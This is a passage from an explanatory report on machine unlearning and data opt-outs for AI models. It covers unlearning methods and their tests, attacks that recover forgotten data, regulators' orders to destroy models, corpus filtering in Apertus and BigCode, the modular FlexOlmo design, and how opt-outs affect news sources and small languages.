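Bourtoule and colleagues tested the method with 20 shards of 50 slices each. It handled eight deletion requests 4.6 times as fast as full retraining on a dataset of customers' purchases, and 18 requests 2.5 times as fast on photographs of house numbers. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points on both. On ImageNet, a much harder test with a thousand kinds of pictures, the method handled 39 requests only 1.4 times as fast. The share of pictures with the right label among the top five guesses fell by 19 points, because each model had seen too few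 examples of each kind.

Developers rarely train large language models with SISA. A model trained on a twentieth of the corpus is much weaker than one trained on all of it, and voting recovers only part of the loss. Every answer also requires running 20 models instead of one. A developer also cannot apply SISA afterwards to a model trained in the ordinary way, as Bogen and colleagues point out about Meta's largest Llama model.

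Bourtoule and colleagues reduced the loss of accuracy by first training one shared model on public data and using shards only for the later, specialised training. With ten shards, top-five accuracy fell by less than a percentage point. This could suit a hospital that adapts a public model to its patients' records. It would not help people who object to web crawling, because their data would be in the shared model, which has no shards.

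They also suggest putting people who are likely to ask for deletion together in a few small shards, so that most of the other models never need retraining. They warn that this could make the predictions less fair. If members of a religious minority opted out more often than others, the developer would have a financial reason to concentrate their data in one shard, and the models trained on the other shards would learn little about them.

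### Approximate unlearning

Most researchers try to adjust the existing weights instead. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, set out the formal condition that theorists use. Let T be the model that comes from training without the forget set, and U the model that comes from training on everything and then unlearning. Both depend partly on chance, since training starts from random weights and takes the data in random order. The condition therefore compares probabilities. For every set R of possible models,

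Pr[U ∈ R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[T ∈ R] + δ

Pr[T ∈ R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[U ∈ R] + δ

Under this definition, any given kind of model must be about as likely after unlearning as after retraining. The number ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ allows a small extra difference. Suppose R is the set of models that recite a certain prayer, ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.001. If retraining would produce such a model 20% of the time, unlearning must produce one between about 18% and 22% of the time. If ε and δ are both zero, the two probabilities must be equal. Retraining and SISA achieve this, which is called exact unlearning.

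The second inequality rules out a model that produces the removed material much less often than retrained models would. If most retrained models could reproduce the prayer because other websites quote it, a model that always refuses to do so fails the condition.

For large language models, nobody has a practical way to guarantee this condition without exact retraining, and a guarantee may be impossible for methods that use only the forget set. Developers train a language model in stages, for example on web text, then on instructions, then on examples of refusing harmful requests. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) proved for a simple kind of model that if two copies have learned the same data in a different order, applying the same method of this kind to both drives them further apart, so at most one can end up close to the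 retrained model.

They found the same pattern in language models with 1 to 14 billion weights. They trained each model on four datasets in four different orders, then applied the same unlearning procedure to one dataset. The effect of unlearning on the models' accuracy in school mathematics varied by more than 20% depending on the order, and the models were slowest to unlearn what they had learned last. The proof does not cover methods that also use the retain set, or training designed with deletion in mind.

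### How developers change the weights

The simplest method reverses training. Ordinary training calculates how each weight affects the model's error, a quantity called the gradient, and moves the weights so that the error falls:

new weights = old weights − step × gradient

Gradient ascent makes the error on the forget set rise instead:

new weights = old weights + step × gradient

If training made "ever" more probable after "for ever and", each step of gradient ascent makes it less probable. The error has no upper limit, so the procedure keeps changing the weights long after the model has stopped reciting the prayer. The model also uses those weights for the rest of its English, and in some experiments two passes through the forget set were enough to ruin a model. Developers often add ordinary training on the retain set to repair the damage as it occurs, which makes the method more stable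 but requires more computation.

Negative preference optimisation, or NPO, makes the push fade. It compares the probability p that the model now gives to a forbidden text with the probability p₀ that the original model gave it. In its simplest setting, it multiplies each gradient ascent step by

2p / (p + p₀).

At the start, the text's probability p equals its original value p₀, and the multiplier on the weight updates is 1. The multiplier falls to 0.18 when the text is a tenth as probable as it was, and to 0.02 when it is a hundredth as probable, so the weights almost stop moving. The model usually keeps more of its other abilities than it does under gradient ascent. But making a text improbable does not necessarily remove what the model learned from it.

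A third method, representation misdirection (RMU), changes the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. When the text resembles the forget set, RMU pushes these numbers in a random direction, so later layers receive something close to noise. It keeps the numbers near their original values for text in the retain set.

*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) measured how far such changes spread, using a benchmark of hazardous knowledge in biology and computer security. It compared the forbidden material with harmless material from the same fields and with ordinary Wikipedia text. In an 8-billion-weight Llama model, RMU left the Wikipedia text unaffected. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts a text, rose about ten-thousandfold on the forbidden material, as intended, but also about a hundredfold on the harmless material from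 the same fields.

A test that covered only the forbidden topic and general text would have missed this damage. If the same happens with other subjects, a developer who makes a model unlearn one community's prayers could also damage its knowledge of a neighbouring community's prayers in the same language. Three of the 12 methods that Ataee and Triantafillou compared barely changed this model's weights, and the same method could behave differently in another model.

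### Testing whether a model has forgotten

Two test collections from 2024 shaped research on unlearning. TOFU contains 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. Testers train a model on all 4,000 pairs and then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because the authors do not exist, the model can have learned about them only from this training. The dataset is also small enough that testers can train a second model without the forgotten authors for comparison. MUSE uses news articles and the Harry Potter books. It checks, among other things, whether the model still repeats the text, answers questions about it, or shows signs of having been trained on it.

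Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, criticise later studies that departed from TOFU's intended use by dropping its comparison model and counting any failure to answer as success. Under that rule, a model that refuses to answer gets the best score, whereas a model retrained without the data would often get an answer partly right by making a sensible guess.

The measures used to test unlearning can mislead. In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) trained 30 models that knew a set of facts from the TOFU benchmark and 30 that did not, then checked whether 12 common measures could tell them apart. One of these measures counts the words that an answer shares with the correct one. When one model from each group was compared, the model that knew the facts scored higher 79% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

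Harder tests often recover knowledge that a model seemed to have unlearned. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) applied four unlearning methods, including NPO and RMU, to a small Llama model that had learned about TOFU's fictional authors. Several methods scored above 0.91 out of 1 on TOFU's main measure of forgetting. The researchers then had a second language model repeatedly rephrase the questions. Depending on the method, 73% to 84% of these attempts drew out some of the supposedly forgotten information, compared with about 88% for a model that had unlearned nothing.

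Those figures rest on 40 questions about two invented authors, and a program judged the answers. People who checked ten of its verdicts agreed with seven, so the true rates could be noticeably different. Asking the questions in seven other languages recovered only about 3%. Even so, if unlearning barely changes what a determined attack can recover, it has mostly taught the model not to answer direct questions.

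Further training can also restore what a model seemed to have lost. Any model can learn a text it is trained on, so Dorna and colleagues compared how quickly unlearned models relearned the material with how quickly a model that had never seen it learned it. Many of the unlearned models were faster. Some recover the material even after training on unrelated data.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) attributes the recovery of unlearned information to the fact that most methods change the main patterns in a model's internal activity, which further training easily restores. Changing the minor patterns instead reduced the recovery considerably. The method in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) also resisted recovery better than gradient ascent and NPO, though less well than retraining.

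How much it matters that unlearned data can be recovered depends on the objection and on who holds the model's weights. A songwriter may be satisfied if ordinary users can no longer get the lyrics, and a company that keeps the model on its own servers can watch for attempts to extract them. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can train the model further in private to try to recover the data. For a monk who believes that no machine should hold a prayer, a successful recovery shows that the model still contained it.

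### Why rare data are harder to remove

Feldman showed that models have to memorise rare examples more than common ones, so data from small groups may be harder to remove. Wei, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning*, tested this with emails from the American energy company Enron. Many of the emails contain phone numbers. Houston's area code, 713, occurs 135,307 times, and the rarest, 484, occurs once.

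The researchers trained models on these emails and had each model unlearn 1% of them. In the first test they picked the 1% at random, as earlier studies had. In the second they used the same emails but replaced each area code with the rarest one before training, so any difference in the result had to come from the area code. In the third they picked real emails with the least common area codes.

They then measured privacy leakage. A program looks at how well the model predicts an email and guesses whether the email was in the training data. The leakage score is the program's success on the unlearned model compared with its success on a retrained one, so zero is ideal. If the program does no better than chance on the retrained model and is right 50% of the time, a score of 0.3 means that it is right 65% of the time on the unlearned model. These are the scores for GPT-2, the smaller of the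 two models, with the most sensitive of three guessing programs:

| Method | Random emails | Same emails, rarest area code | Emails with rare area codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.300 | 0.447 | 0.524 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.151 | 0.242 | 0.171 |
| SCRUB | 0.295 | 0.450 | 0.527 |
| Langevin unlearning | 0.160 | 0.258 | 0.264 |

SCRUB trains the model to differ from the original model on the forget set and match it on the retain set, but it had almost no effect here. Langevin unlearning, which continues training on the retain set while adding random noise, nearly halved the leakage in every case, but the emails with rare area codes still leaked 65% more than the random ones. Rare data leaked at least 20% more in most combinations of the six methods, three datasets and two models.

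There were exceptions. In the larger model, Llama 2 7B, gradient ascent overshot, making the unlearned emails less familiar to the model than emails it had not been trained on. The overshoot was greater for the random emails than for the rare ones. Overshooting also leaks information, because a text that is unusually unfamiliar to a model may be one that somebody asked to have removed.

An average hides such differences because rare data hardly affect it. Suppose a company unlearns the data of 1,000 people, ten of whom belong to a small community. If the leakage is 0.5 for the ten and 0.2 for the other 990, the company can truthfully report an average of 0.203. Wei and colleagues recommend reporting the worst of the three cases instead of the average.

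The researchers use "minority" to mean any data that are under-represented in the training set, not necessarily data about a demographic group. An area code is only a stand-in for belonging to a small people or religion, and the models were small and old even when the paper appeared. But the cause is that models memorise rare data more strongly, and that applies to data about people too. A member of a small community who asks for deletion probably has more to gain from it than others, and is probably less likely to get it in full.

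Deleting some people's data can also expose other people's. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (2026) proves that, for some tasks, an attacker who controls a few participants can reconstruct nearly all the training data by having those participants withdraw, even if the developer retrains perfectly each time. For example, suppose a model reports only the median age of a group whose real members are 31, 44 and 58, and an attacker has enrolled two invented members aged 0. The median is 31. When the invented members withdraw, it rises to 44, and the attacker has learned two people's exact ages. Large language models are far more complicated, but a very small community has reason to be cautious if a developer publishes a new version after each withdrawal.

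### What law and policy can expect

Some lawmakers and companies have hoped that unlearning would let developers satisfy deletion requests without giving up their models. In a 2024 paper, Bogen and colleagues argue that this hope confuses removal, which takes the influence of particular data out of a model's weights, with suppression, which makes certain outputs less likely. Most unlearning methods for generative AI suppress outputs, so they might not satisfy a law that requires removal.

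Removing data from a training set doesn't guarantee that a model won't generate similar content either. The image generator CommonCanvas was trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, but it can still draw Mickey Mouse because those pictures include people's holiday photographs of the character. Developers also can't clearly define which data belongs to a concept. Removing everything connected with Spider-Man, for example, might mean removing spiders and the colours red and blue.

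Bogen and colleagues still see some value in removal. If the complaint is that a company used somebody's data without consent, taking the data out may fully resolve it, even if the model can still make guesses about that person. This reasoning fits many religious objections well. The woman who began to wear a headscarf after her team photograph appeared online objects to the use of that photograph, and a model trained without it would meet her objection, whatever else it could draw.

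They advise judges and policymakers to ask whether a developer has made reasonable efforts, and not to expect perfect results. They also doubt that the technology will improve much soon. Their advice is sound for suppression, which no test has shown to be complete, but too lenient for removal, because a developer can always leave the data out of its next model.

The replies accept much of the criticism and try to repair the concept. Triantafillou, who also co-wrote the earlier paper, and colleagues would use "untraining" for removing the influence of particular examples and "unlearning" for removing everything the model has learned about a subject, including what it learned from examples outside the forget set. A model that has successfully unlearned a subject should then resemble one trained without any examples of it. This gives developers a definite target when removing a style or a ceremony,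 but the researchers concede that in practice nobody may be able to list all the examples.

Yoon and colleagues would instead keep "machine unlearning" for what Triantafillou and colleagues call untraining, and call everything else suppression, editing or refusal. Their main worry is that a model may keep abilities it gained from the data. Suppose a developer trains a model on somebody's worked mathematics solutions without permission and later has to unlearn them. If the model can no longer reproduce those solutions but still solves hard problems because of them, the data's influence remains.

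By that test, making Whisper refuse to transcribe Māori would not be enough. Whisper would have to be as poor at Māori as a model trained without the Māori recordings. Te Hiku objected partly to what OpenAI had built from those recordings, and only the stricter test addresses that objection.

Most unlearning methods also need the forget set, so a company has to keep the data that a person wants deleted until the work is finished. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) notes that the GDPR permits such temporary storage. It proposes that developers record auxiliary information during training and use it later in place of the original data, which they could then delete at once. The paper accepts that lawmakers cannot demand what is technically infeasible, but expresses hope that better methods will allow stricter deletion deadlines.

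### Orders to destroy a model

Regulators can also order a company to delete the whole model. American lawyers call this algorithmic disgorgement or, often in copyright cases, model destruction. The best-known order concerned Everalbum, a California company that ran a photo storage app called Ever.

Everalbum told users that it would not apply face recognition to their photos unless they turned the feature on, according to *FTC Orders Photo App to Delete Algorithms Built on Personal Data* (2021), a notice by the American privacy group EPIC. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, alleged that the company had switched the feature on for everyone outside three US states and the European Union, with no way to turn it off. The company had also promised to delete the photos of people who closed their accounts, but had kept them.

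According to the JOLT Digest, a Harvard law journal's online commentary, the company also used the pictures to develop face recognition, which it sold to businesses under the name Ever AI and later Paravision.

The settlement, which the FTC (2021) made final that May, required Everalbum to delete the photos and videos of people who had closed their accounts, and the models and algorithms it had developed from users' pictures. Everalbum also had to delete the face embeddings, the lists of numbers that describe each face, according to the World Privacy Forum's *FTC proposes precedent setting face recognition settlement*. Commissioner Rohit Chopra said that the FTC had previously let companies keep algorithms built from improperly obtained data. Rebecca Slaughter, then the FTC's acting chair, argued that violators should give up "not only the ill-gotten data, but also the benefits" (quoted in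 the law firm Weil, Gotshal & Manges' *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created from Unlawfully Acquired Data*, 2021).

The FTC later ordered the company formerly called Weight Watchers to destroy algorithms built from children's data, and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete algorithms it had developed from images of customers' faces. All three cases concerned specialised systems. As of early December 2026, no regulator or court appears to have ordered the destruction of a large general-purpose model.

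In its 2023 lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, the New York Times asked the court to order the destruction of models trained on its articles. In 2025 Anthropic settled authors' claims over pirated books by agreeing to pay $1.5 billion and destroy the pirated files, but it kept its models. In Europe, an order to delete a model has to be proportionate, and Bogen and colleagues think that deleting a whole model because one person asks for erasure would probably stretch the GDPR too far.

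Everalbum was an easier case than a chatbot for two reasons. First, its product was built from its users' pictures, so destroying the algorithms took away roughly what the company had gained from them. In a general-purpose model, one person's data are a tiny part of the corpus, and millions of other people use the result. Second, Everalbum had broken promises to its own users. A developer that copies an illustrator's portfolio from the web has usually promised her nothing, so it is harder to accuse of deception.

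An order to destroy a model would not affect copies of its published weights that others had already downloaded. The developer could also train a replacement on the same data unless the order covered the training corpus too.

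## Building models that can honour opt-outs

Retraining a finished model without somebody's data is expensive, and trying to remove the data without retraining is unreliable. Developers who expect objections can leave the data out before training, or train the model in parts so that they can later remove the part that learned from one owner's data. Once a model is in use, its operator can still restrict what users request and receive.

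### Applying today's opt-outs to old copies

Apertus is a family of language models that two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, developed with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, explain how they applied current robots.txt files to pages that crawlers had copied years earlier:

1. They ranked websites by how much text each had contributed to the FineWeb dataset and its multilingual counterpart, FineWeb-2, and took the top million English sites and the top million others.
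2. In January 2025 they fetched the robots.txt file of every site that was still online.
3. If a file blocked any of eleven AI-related crawlers, or all crawlers, they deleted the blocked text from every crawl back to 2013.

The religious community whose prayers Common Crawl copied in 2019 blocked AI crawlers in 2023. This method would remove the 2019 copy if the community's website was among the two million. A small site might not be, and the developers kept the text of sites whose robots.txt they could not find.

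The rule is also generous in treating a block against one company as a refusal to all of them. Blocks on GPTBot covered 82% of the English documents that the developers removed, while blocks on AI2Bot, the crawler of the Allen Institute for AI, covered only 6%. A developer who respects only the blocks that name its own crawler can therefore miss most refusals.

The filter removed about 8% of Apertus's English text and 4% of the rest. The developers then trained models with 8 billion and 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages.

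The developers also tried to stop the models from reciting the text that remained. Training normally corrects the model's prediction of every token. A method called Goldfish loss skips about one token in 50, chosen based on the words before it, so repeated copies of a text have the same gaps. The model has to guess at each gap and tends to stray from the original. The developers tested this by putting passages from old books into the corpus up to 128 times, and the method still strongly suppressed word-for-word recall. But if another website has a slightly different version of a prayer, the gaps can fall elsewhere, and the model can learn the missing words there. The method also doesn't stop the model from learning a text's content or style.

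*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes the next version, which can also process images and sound. Its developers continued training from the first version's weights. Even if they left out the text of somebody who opted out after January 2025, the weights would still reflect what the first version learned from it.

Images were harder to filter. For MINT-1T, a collection of web pages with their pictures, the exclusion list removed about 2% of the material. The developers also considered keeping only pages from sites whose robots.txt they had on record, which would have removed about 96%. Nearly all of the extra material removed would have come from sites whose wishes nobody had checked, so choosing between the two rules was close to choosing between opt-out and opt-in. Some other datasets, such as CommonPool, record only where an image file is stored, and others record only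 the name of an earlier dataset. Xu and colleagues note that it is not technically possible to filter these datasets by website.

### Opting out by request

BigCode, a project led by Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow, let people ask for their code to be removed from The Stack, a dataset it released in 2022. The dataset contains source code from GitHub, where programmers publish their projects. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023) explains that BigCode used only code under permissive licences, which allow wide reuse. It added an opt-out because many programmers had chosen those licences before anyone trained models on code.

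Programmers can enter their GitHub username in a tool called "Am I in The Stack", see which of their repositories the dataset includes, and request removal in about two clicks. Since the request comes from a GitHub account, software can check that the account owns the repository. Spawning's registry for artists, by contrast, did not initially check who owned a picture.

Few people used BigCode's opt-out tool. According to *SantaCoder* (2023), the first nine requests covered 299 repositories. The dataset already excluded 161 of these because they lacked a permissive licence, and BigCode removed the other 138 from the next version. By the time it prepared the data for its larger model, StarCoder, 44 people had opted out. Some wanted an opt-in or thought it unfair to use their code without payment, while others feared legal liability or wanted to protect personal information. In interviews and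 workshops with 50 participants, mostly researchers and software professionals, nobody interviewed wanted to opt out, but they valued knowing about the dataset and having the choice. Programmers who don't attend workshops on data rights are less likely to have heard of the tool, so the 44 opt-outs don't show how many others would have objected.

BigCode also tried to apply opt-outs to copies that people had already downloaded. According to *The Stack* (2022), it planned to update the dataset every three months, and everyone who downloaded it had to agree to use the newest allowed version. By May 2023 the dataset had been downloaded 50,200 times, and BigCode could hardly check what had happened to those copies. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) reports that the maintainers also update the second version of The Stack to respect opt-outs.

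As *StarCoder* (2023) acknowledges, the opt-out covers only individual repositories, and a permissive licence lets anyone copy code into another one. A removal also doesn't reach datasets that others have already made from The Stack. Apertus was trained on one of these, StarCoderData, which was made from a version of The Stack that reflected opt-out requests up to February 2023. A programmer who opted out in 2024 was too late for that dataset, unless somebody removed the code separately.

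### What a model loses

Developers often argue that they need the data of people who object. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, using the robots.txt filter that Apertus also used. They made a second version of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, by removing the sites that had opted out, which made it 8% smaller. They then trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on 100 billion tokens from each version. For a third model, they also removed 1,158 news publishers, to simulate all of them opting out in future.

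| Training text | Average score on ten general tests |
|---|---|
| Everything | 42.5% |
| Without sites that opted out | 42.8% |
| Also without 1,158 news publishers | 42.6% |

Differences this small are noise. The filtered model did worse on questions about facts from tables and lists, and on false statements designed to mislead language models.

Medicine was also an exception. The researchers trained a model on 1.6 trillion tokens of filtered data, then continued training on 100 billion more, with or without the medical sites that had opted out. The model trained with those sites scored 63.0% on biomedical research questions, compared with 61.4% without them. On a test of health and science claims, the scores were 46.9% and 44.5%. Adding back news sites or mathematics and science sites made no consistent difference.

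These models were very small, and a loss in performance is hard to detect in models that are already weak. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test with four possible answers to each question, both versions scored 32%, not far above the 25% that guessing would give. Fan and colleagues don't know whether the gap would grow in larger models. Apertus is much larger and did well among fully open models, but its developers did not train an unfiltered version for comparison.

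Another reason the loss was small is that much of the opted-out text remained after filtering. Before filtering, 0.354% of the documents shared a passage of 50 consecutive words or word pieces with a *New York Times* article. After filtering, 0.267% still did, about three quarters as many, often because other sites had republished the articles. The filtered model reproduced somewhat less of the newspaper's text, with the longest matching run about 8% shorter on average, and answered slightly fewer questions about the articles' content. A small loss for the developer is good news for objectors only if the filter removed their work.

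### Corpora of openly licensed text

A developer can avoid much of this problem by using only text that anyone may reuse. *The Common Pile v0.1*, a 2025 paper by Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, describes eight terabytes of text from 30 sources, all in the public domain or under open licences. The team trained two models with 7 billion weights each, one on one trillion tokens and the other on two trillion. The models performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which were trained on similar amounts of text that wasn't limited to these kinds of sources.

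Llama 1 and 2 came out in 2023, so this result does not show that openly licensed text would be enough for a leading model today. Eight terabytes is roughly two trillion tokens, while Apertus used 15 trillion.

An open licence resembles an opt-in, but it comes from the copyright holder, not from the people in a picture, such as village elders. The public domain includes old prayers and songs and many early accounts of Indigenous ceremonies by missionaries and anthropologists, and the Common Pile includes books published before 1929. A corpus of openly licensed and public domain work suits an illustrator who has never released her work under an open licence. For a community that objects to the use of its old texts, it can be worse than a filtered web crawl, because nobody needs permission to include them.

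### A separate module for each owner

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) is a language model designed so that one owner's data affects only one removable part. A language model processes text in many layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention combines information from the preceding tokens (words or parts of words), and then a smaller network processes each token. FlexOlmo has several versions of that smaller network, called experts, and a router that chooses among them.

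1. The developers train an ordinary model with 7 billion weights on public text and give it to the data owners.
2. An owner, for example a newspaper, copies the model's smaller networks and trains the copy on its own articles, on its own computers. The original networks and the attention mechanism stay frozen, so training cannot change them.
3. The newspaper also trains a router entry, a list of numbers that describes what its articles are about.
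4. It sends the developers the trained expert and the router entry, but keeps the articles. The developers combine the experts into one model without further training.

When somebody uses the model, the router scores each expert for each token and combines the results of the best ones. Suppose the public expert scores 2, the news expert 1 and a mathematics expert −1, and the model uses the best two. A standard formula, softmax, converts the scores into shares of

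e² / (e² + e¹) ≈ 73% for the public expert and 27% for the news expert.

If the newspaper withdraws, the developers delete its expert and its router entry. The best two experts are then the public and mathematics ones, with shares of 95% and 5%. No weights trained on the newspaper's articles remain in the model, and the developers don't have to retrain anything.

Shi and colleagues tested a model that combined the public expert with seven others, trained on text such as news, code and academic papers. Its average score on 31 tasks was 52.4, against 42.4 for the public model alone. In a smaller experiment, a model with four experts scored 47.8. An ordinary model trained on all the same data together scored 46.3 with the same amount of computation and 51.5 with twice as much. When the researchers removed the news expert, the model became worse at writing news but hardly changed on unrelated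 tasks. The "private" datasets in these experiments were mostly public text that the researchers had set aside to simulate private collections.

The newspaper also has to consider whether its expert would reveal the text of its articles. The researchers tested this risk with the mathematics expert by giving models the openings of 10,000 documents and counting how many they completed almost exactly within ten attempts. The public model, which had not been trained on these documents, completed 0.1%, the mathematics expert alone 1.6%, and the combined model 0.7%. Owners with sensitive data can use a training method that limits memorisation.

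The design does not help people whose data is in the public model, which is always present and trained on a large web crawl. An illustrator whose portfolio a crawler copied, or a villager in a visitor's photograph, would have to rely on the developers having filtered that crawl well. Data owners can also withdraw only a whole expert, so if a man named in the newspaper's archive wants his data removed, the newspaper has to retrain its expert without it. If the developers have published the combined model, the newspaper cannot recall the copies of its expert that other people have downloaded.

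The method suits an archive that a community controls much better. In principle, Te Hiku Media, the Māori broadcaster, could contribute to an outside model without handing over its recordings, and could later withdraw. But each expert was trained on 50 billion tokens. At 9,000 words an hour, Te Hiku's digitised archive of around 1,000 hours would come to about nine million words, which is thousands of times less. Nobody has shown that the method works with so little data.

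### Control at the point of use

A company that runs a model on its own servers can set it to refuse certain requests. When OpenAI announced its image generator DALL-E 3 in 2023, it said the program would decline to imitate the style of living artists. Like leaving an artist's work out of the corpus, this stops casual imitation, but a determined user can still describe the style without naming the artist.

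Companies have also withdrawn voices and faces. In May 2024 OpenAI suspended a ChatGPT voice that many people thought resembled Scarlett Johansson's. She had turned down its request to voice the chatbot, and OpenAI said the voice belonged to another actress. In October 2025 OpenAI stopped its video app Sora from depicting Martin Luther King Jr. after his estate complained of disrespectful videos. This is one of the few ways relatives have obtained an opt-out for someone who has died, and it depended on King's fame and OpenAI's ability to change its service quickly.

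Blocking a name can also affect other people who share it. In late 2024 ChatGPT stopped responding whenever it was about to write "David Mayer" or one of several other names. OpenAI blamed a tool that had flagged Mayer's name by mistake. Everyone with a blocked name disappeared from the chatbot's answers, and the abrupt refusals drew attention to the names. If a community wanted to keep a ceremony secret, a chatbot that refused only when people used the ceremony's name would confirm that the name means something. A leaked list of blocked terms would also reveal the names the community wanted to protect.

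For models with published weights, filtering depends on whoever runs them. When the Apertus developers released their first version, they advised users to check every six months for a filter that would remove personal data in line with deletion requests, though no such filter existed yet. Someone who runs the model privately can ignore the advice.

Live search is easier to control, because the chatbot fetches the source when somebody asks a question. OpenAI says that sites that block OAI-SearchBot will not appear in ChatGPT's search answers, except as plain links. But *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) points out that a page ChatGPT fetches for a user becomes part of the conversation. If the company trains on conversations without further filtering, the page can end up in the training data even if its owner has blocked GPTBot,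 OpenAI's training crawler.

None of these controls changes the weights, so neither a refusal nor a good imitation shows whether a model was trained on someone's data. Checking whether an opt-out worked requires looking at the training corpus, which is possible with Apertus but not with most commercial models.

### Asking for consent at each use

Hutiri and colleagues at Sony AI propose checking permissions before each generation. In their design, one program works out which artists or works a request refers to, and a second looks up the owners' conditions in a registry. Anything not in the registry is unavailable. Owners can permit some uses and refuse others, set a time limit, and change their minds later.

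In one example, a user asks for "Rolling in the Deep" in the voice of the singer Grimes. Grimes allows people to use her voice with their own songs, but has not allowed them to put it on somebody else's recording. The program refuses and suggests a request that she does permit. It would also have refused the song itself, which is not in the registry.

This would give an illustrator control over her style, but only when people ask for her by name. Hutiri and colleagues distinguish specific references, such as a song title, from generic ones, such as "ceremonial", and accept that nobody can give consent for a whole genre. A request for "a traditional harvest ceremony in a mountain village" would therefore be allowed, even if the picture closely resembled the one the elders object to. They also acknowledge that many folk songs belong to communities that do not see them as anyone's property,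 but do not say how to resolve disagreements between people with claims to the same work.

They raise further objections to their own proposal. Well-known artists would probably benefit most, because people ask for them more often. Some artists reject generative AI altogether, and better conditions for its use would not satisfy them. Consent at the point of use also comes too late for people who object to the training itself, so the registry would have to work alongside an opt-out from training.

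### What kind of text remains

When many people opt out, the training data changes for everyone who uses the model. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 that regularly publish false or misleading material. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones fully blocked at least one AI crawler, against 9.1% of the misinformation sites. In September 2023, 23% of the reputable sites had done so.

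Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found a similar pattern by political position. In a sample of 3,668 news outlets, 58.0% of the neutral ones blocked GPTBot, compared with 19.6% of left-leaning and 4.1% of right-leaning ones. They also found that the share of FineWeb's text from sources with high factual standards fell from 0.46% in 2020 to 0.26% in 2025. Over the same period, the share of hyperpartisan right-wing material rose by more than a quarter and that of hyperpartisan left-wing material by almost a fifth.

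Opt-outs may not explain all of that shift, because the web itself changed in those five years. Both studies also used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, so they don't independently confirm each other's classification of sites. Neither trained a model to see whether its answers became more partisan. Fan and colleagues found that removing news publishers made almost no difference, but they measured knowledge and reasoning, not political slant.

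Popular websites that now block Common Crawl's crawler had supplied more than 20% of the older FineWeb-Edu text that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti sampled. Even so, the share of FineWeb that counted as educational rose from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% afterwards.

When publishers opt out, a company that can pay for a licence keeps access to careful journalism, while an open project such as Apertus loses it. The *Wall Street Journal*, *The Times* of London, *Bild* and *Le Monde* blocked other AI crawlers but admitted OpenAI's, because they had licensing deals with the company. This is an argument for affordable licences, or for developers to give reliable sources more weight in the corpus. It is a weak argument against opt-outs, since a newspaper has no duty to improve somebody else's product for free.

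### Small languages and dialects

The case that opting out harms one's own group is strongest for language tools. In 2020 researchers at Stanford tested speech recognition programs from five large American companies. The programs got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers, and the researchers thought the likely cause was too few recordings of Black Americans in the training data. If the people whose speech a system transcribes worst withhold their recordings, it will probably go on transcribing them badly.

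So far, in Apertus's data, the losses from website opt-outs outside English have been concentrated in widely used European languages, not small ones. But a single opt-out can remove a large share of a small language's text, which no single website could do to English. If a language has 10,000 pages on the web and one broadcaster published 4,000 of them, the broadcaster's opt-out removes 40% of that language's pages from the corpus.

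Opt-outs may also lower the quality of the text that remains. *MIT Technology Review* reported in 2025 that people who did not speak Greenlandic had filled the Greenlandic Wikipedia with faulty machine translations, and that its administrator had asked for it to be closed. When fluent speakers withdraw their writing and such text stays online, a model still produces the language but learns more mistakes, which people learning the language may then pick up from it.

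A better model does not necessarily help the people it describes. A program that understands a minority's speech well can help its members dictate letters, but it can also help the police search their phone calls. A company that owns the program decides its price and uses, and can drop the language when it stops being profitable. Te Hiku avoided depending on such a company by building its own speech recognition.

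The harm from one person opting out is also easy to overstate. One speaker of a language with ten million speakers can opt out without noticeably affecting a model. In a language with 500 speakers, each person matters, but a developer can realistically ask for permission. The usual excuse for an opt-out rule, that there are too many people to ask, therefore applies least to the languages where each person's data matters most.

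Apertus's developers supplemented their web crawl with a separate set of training examples in Romansh, which has perhaps 60,000 speakers in Switzerland, and published the set. A small collection can improve a model where a crawl offers little good text, and fluent speakers can decide what goes into it. But publishing the collection lets every other developer use it too. A community that wants to limit who benefits would have to keep the examples private and share them under contract, or train its own part of the model, as FlexOlmo allows.
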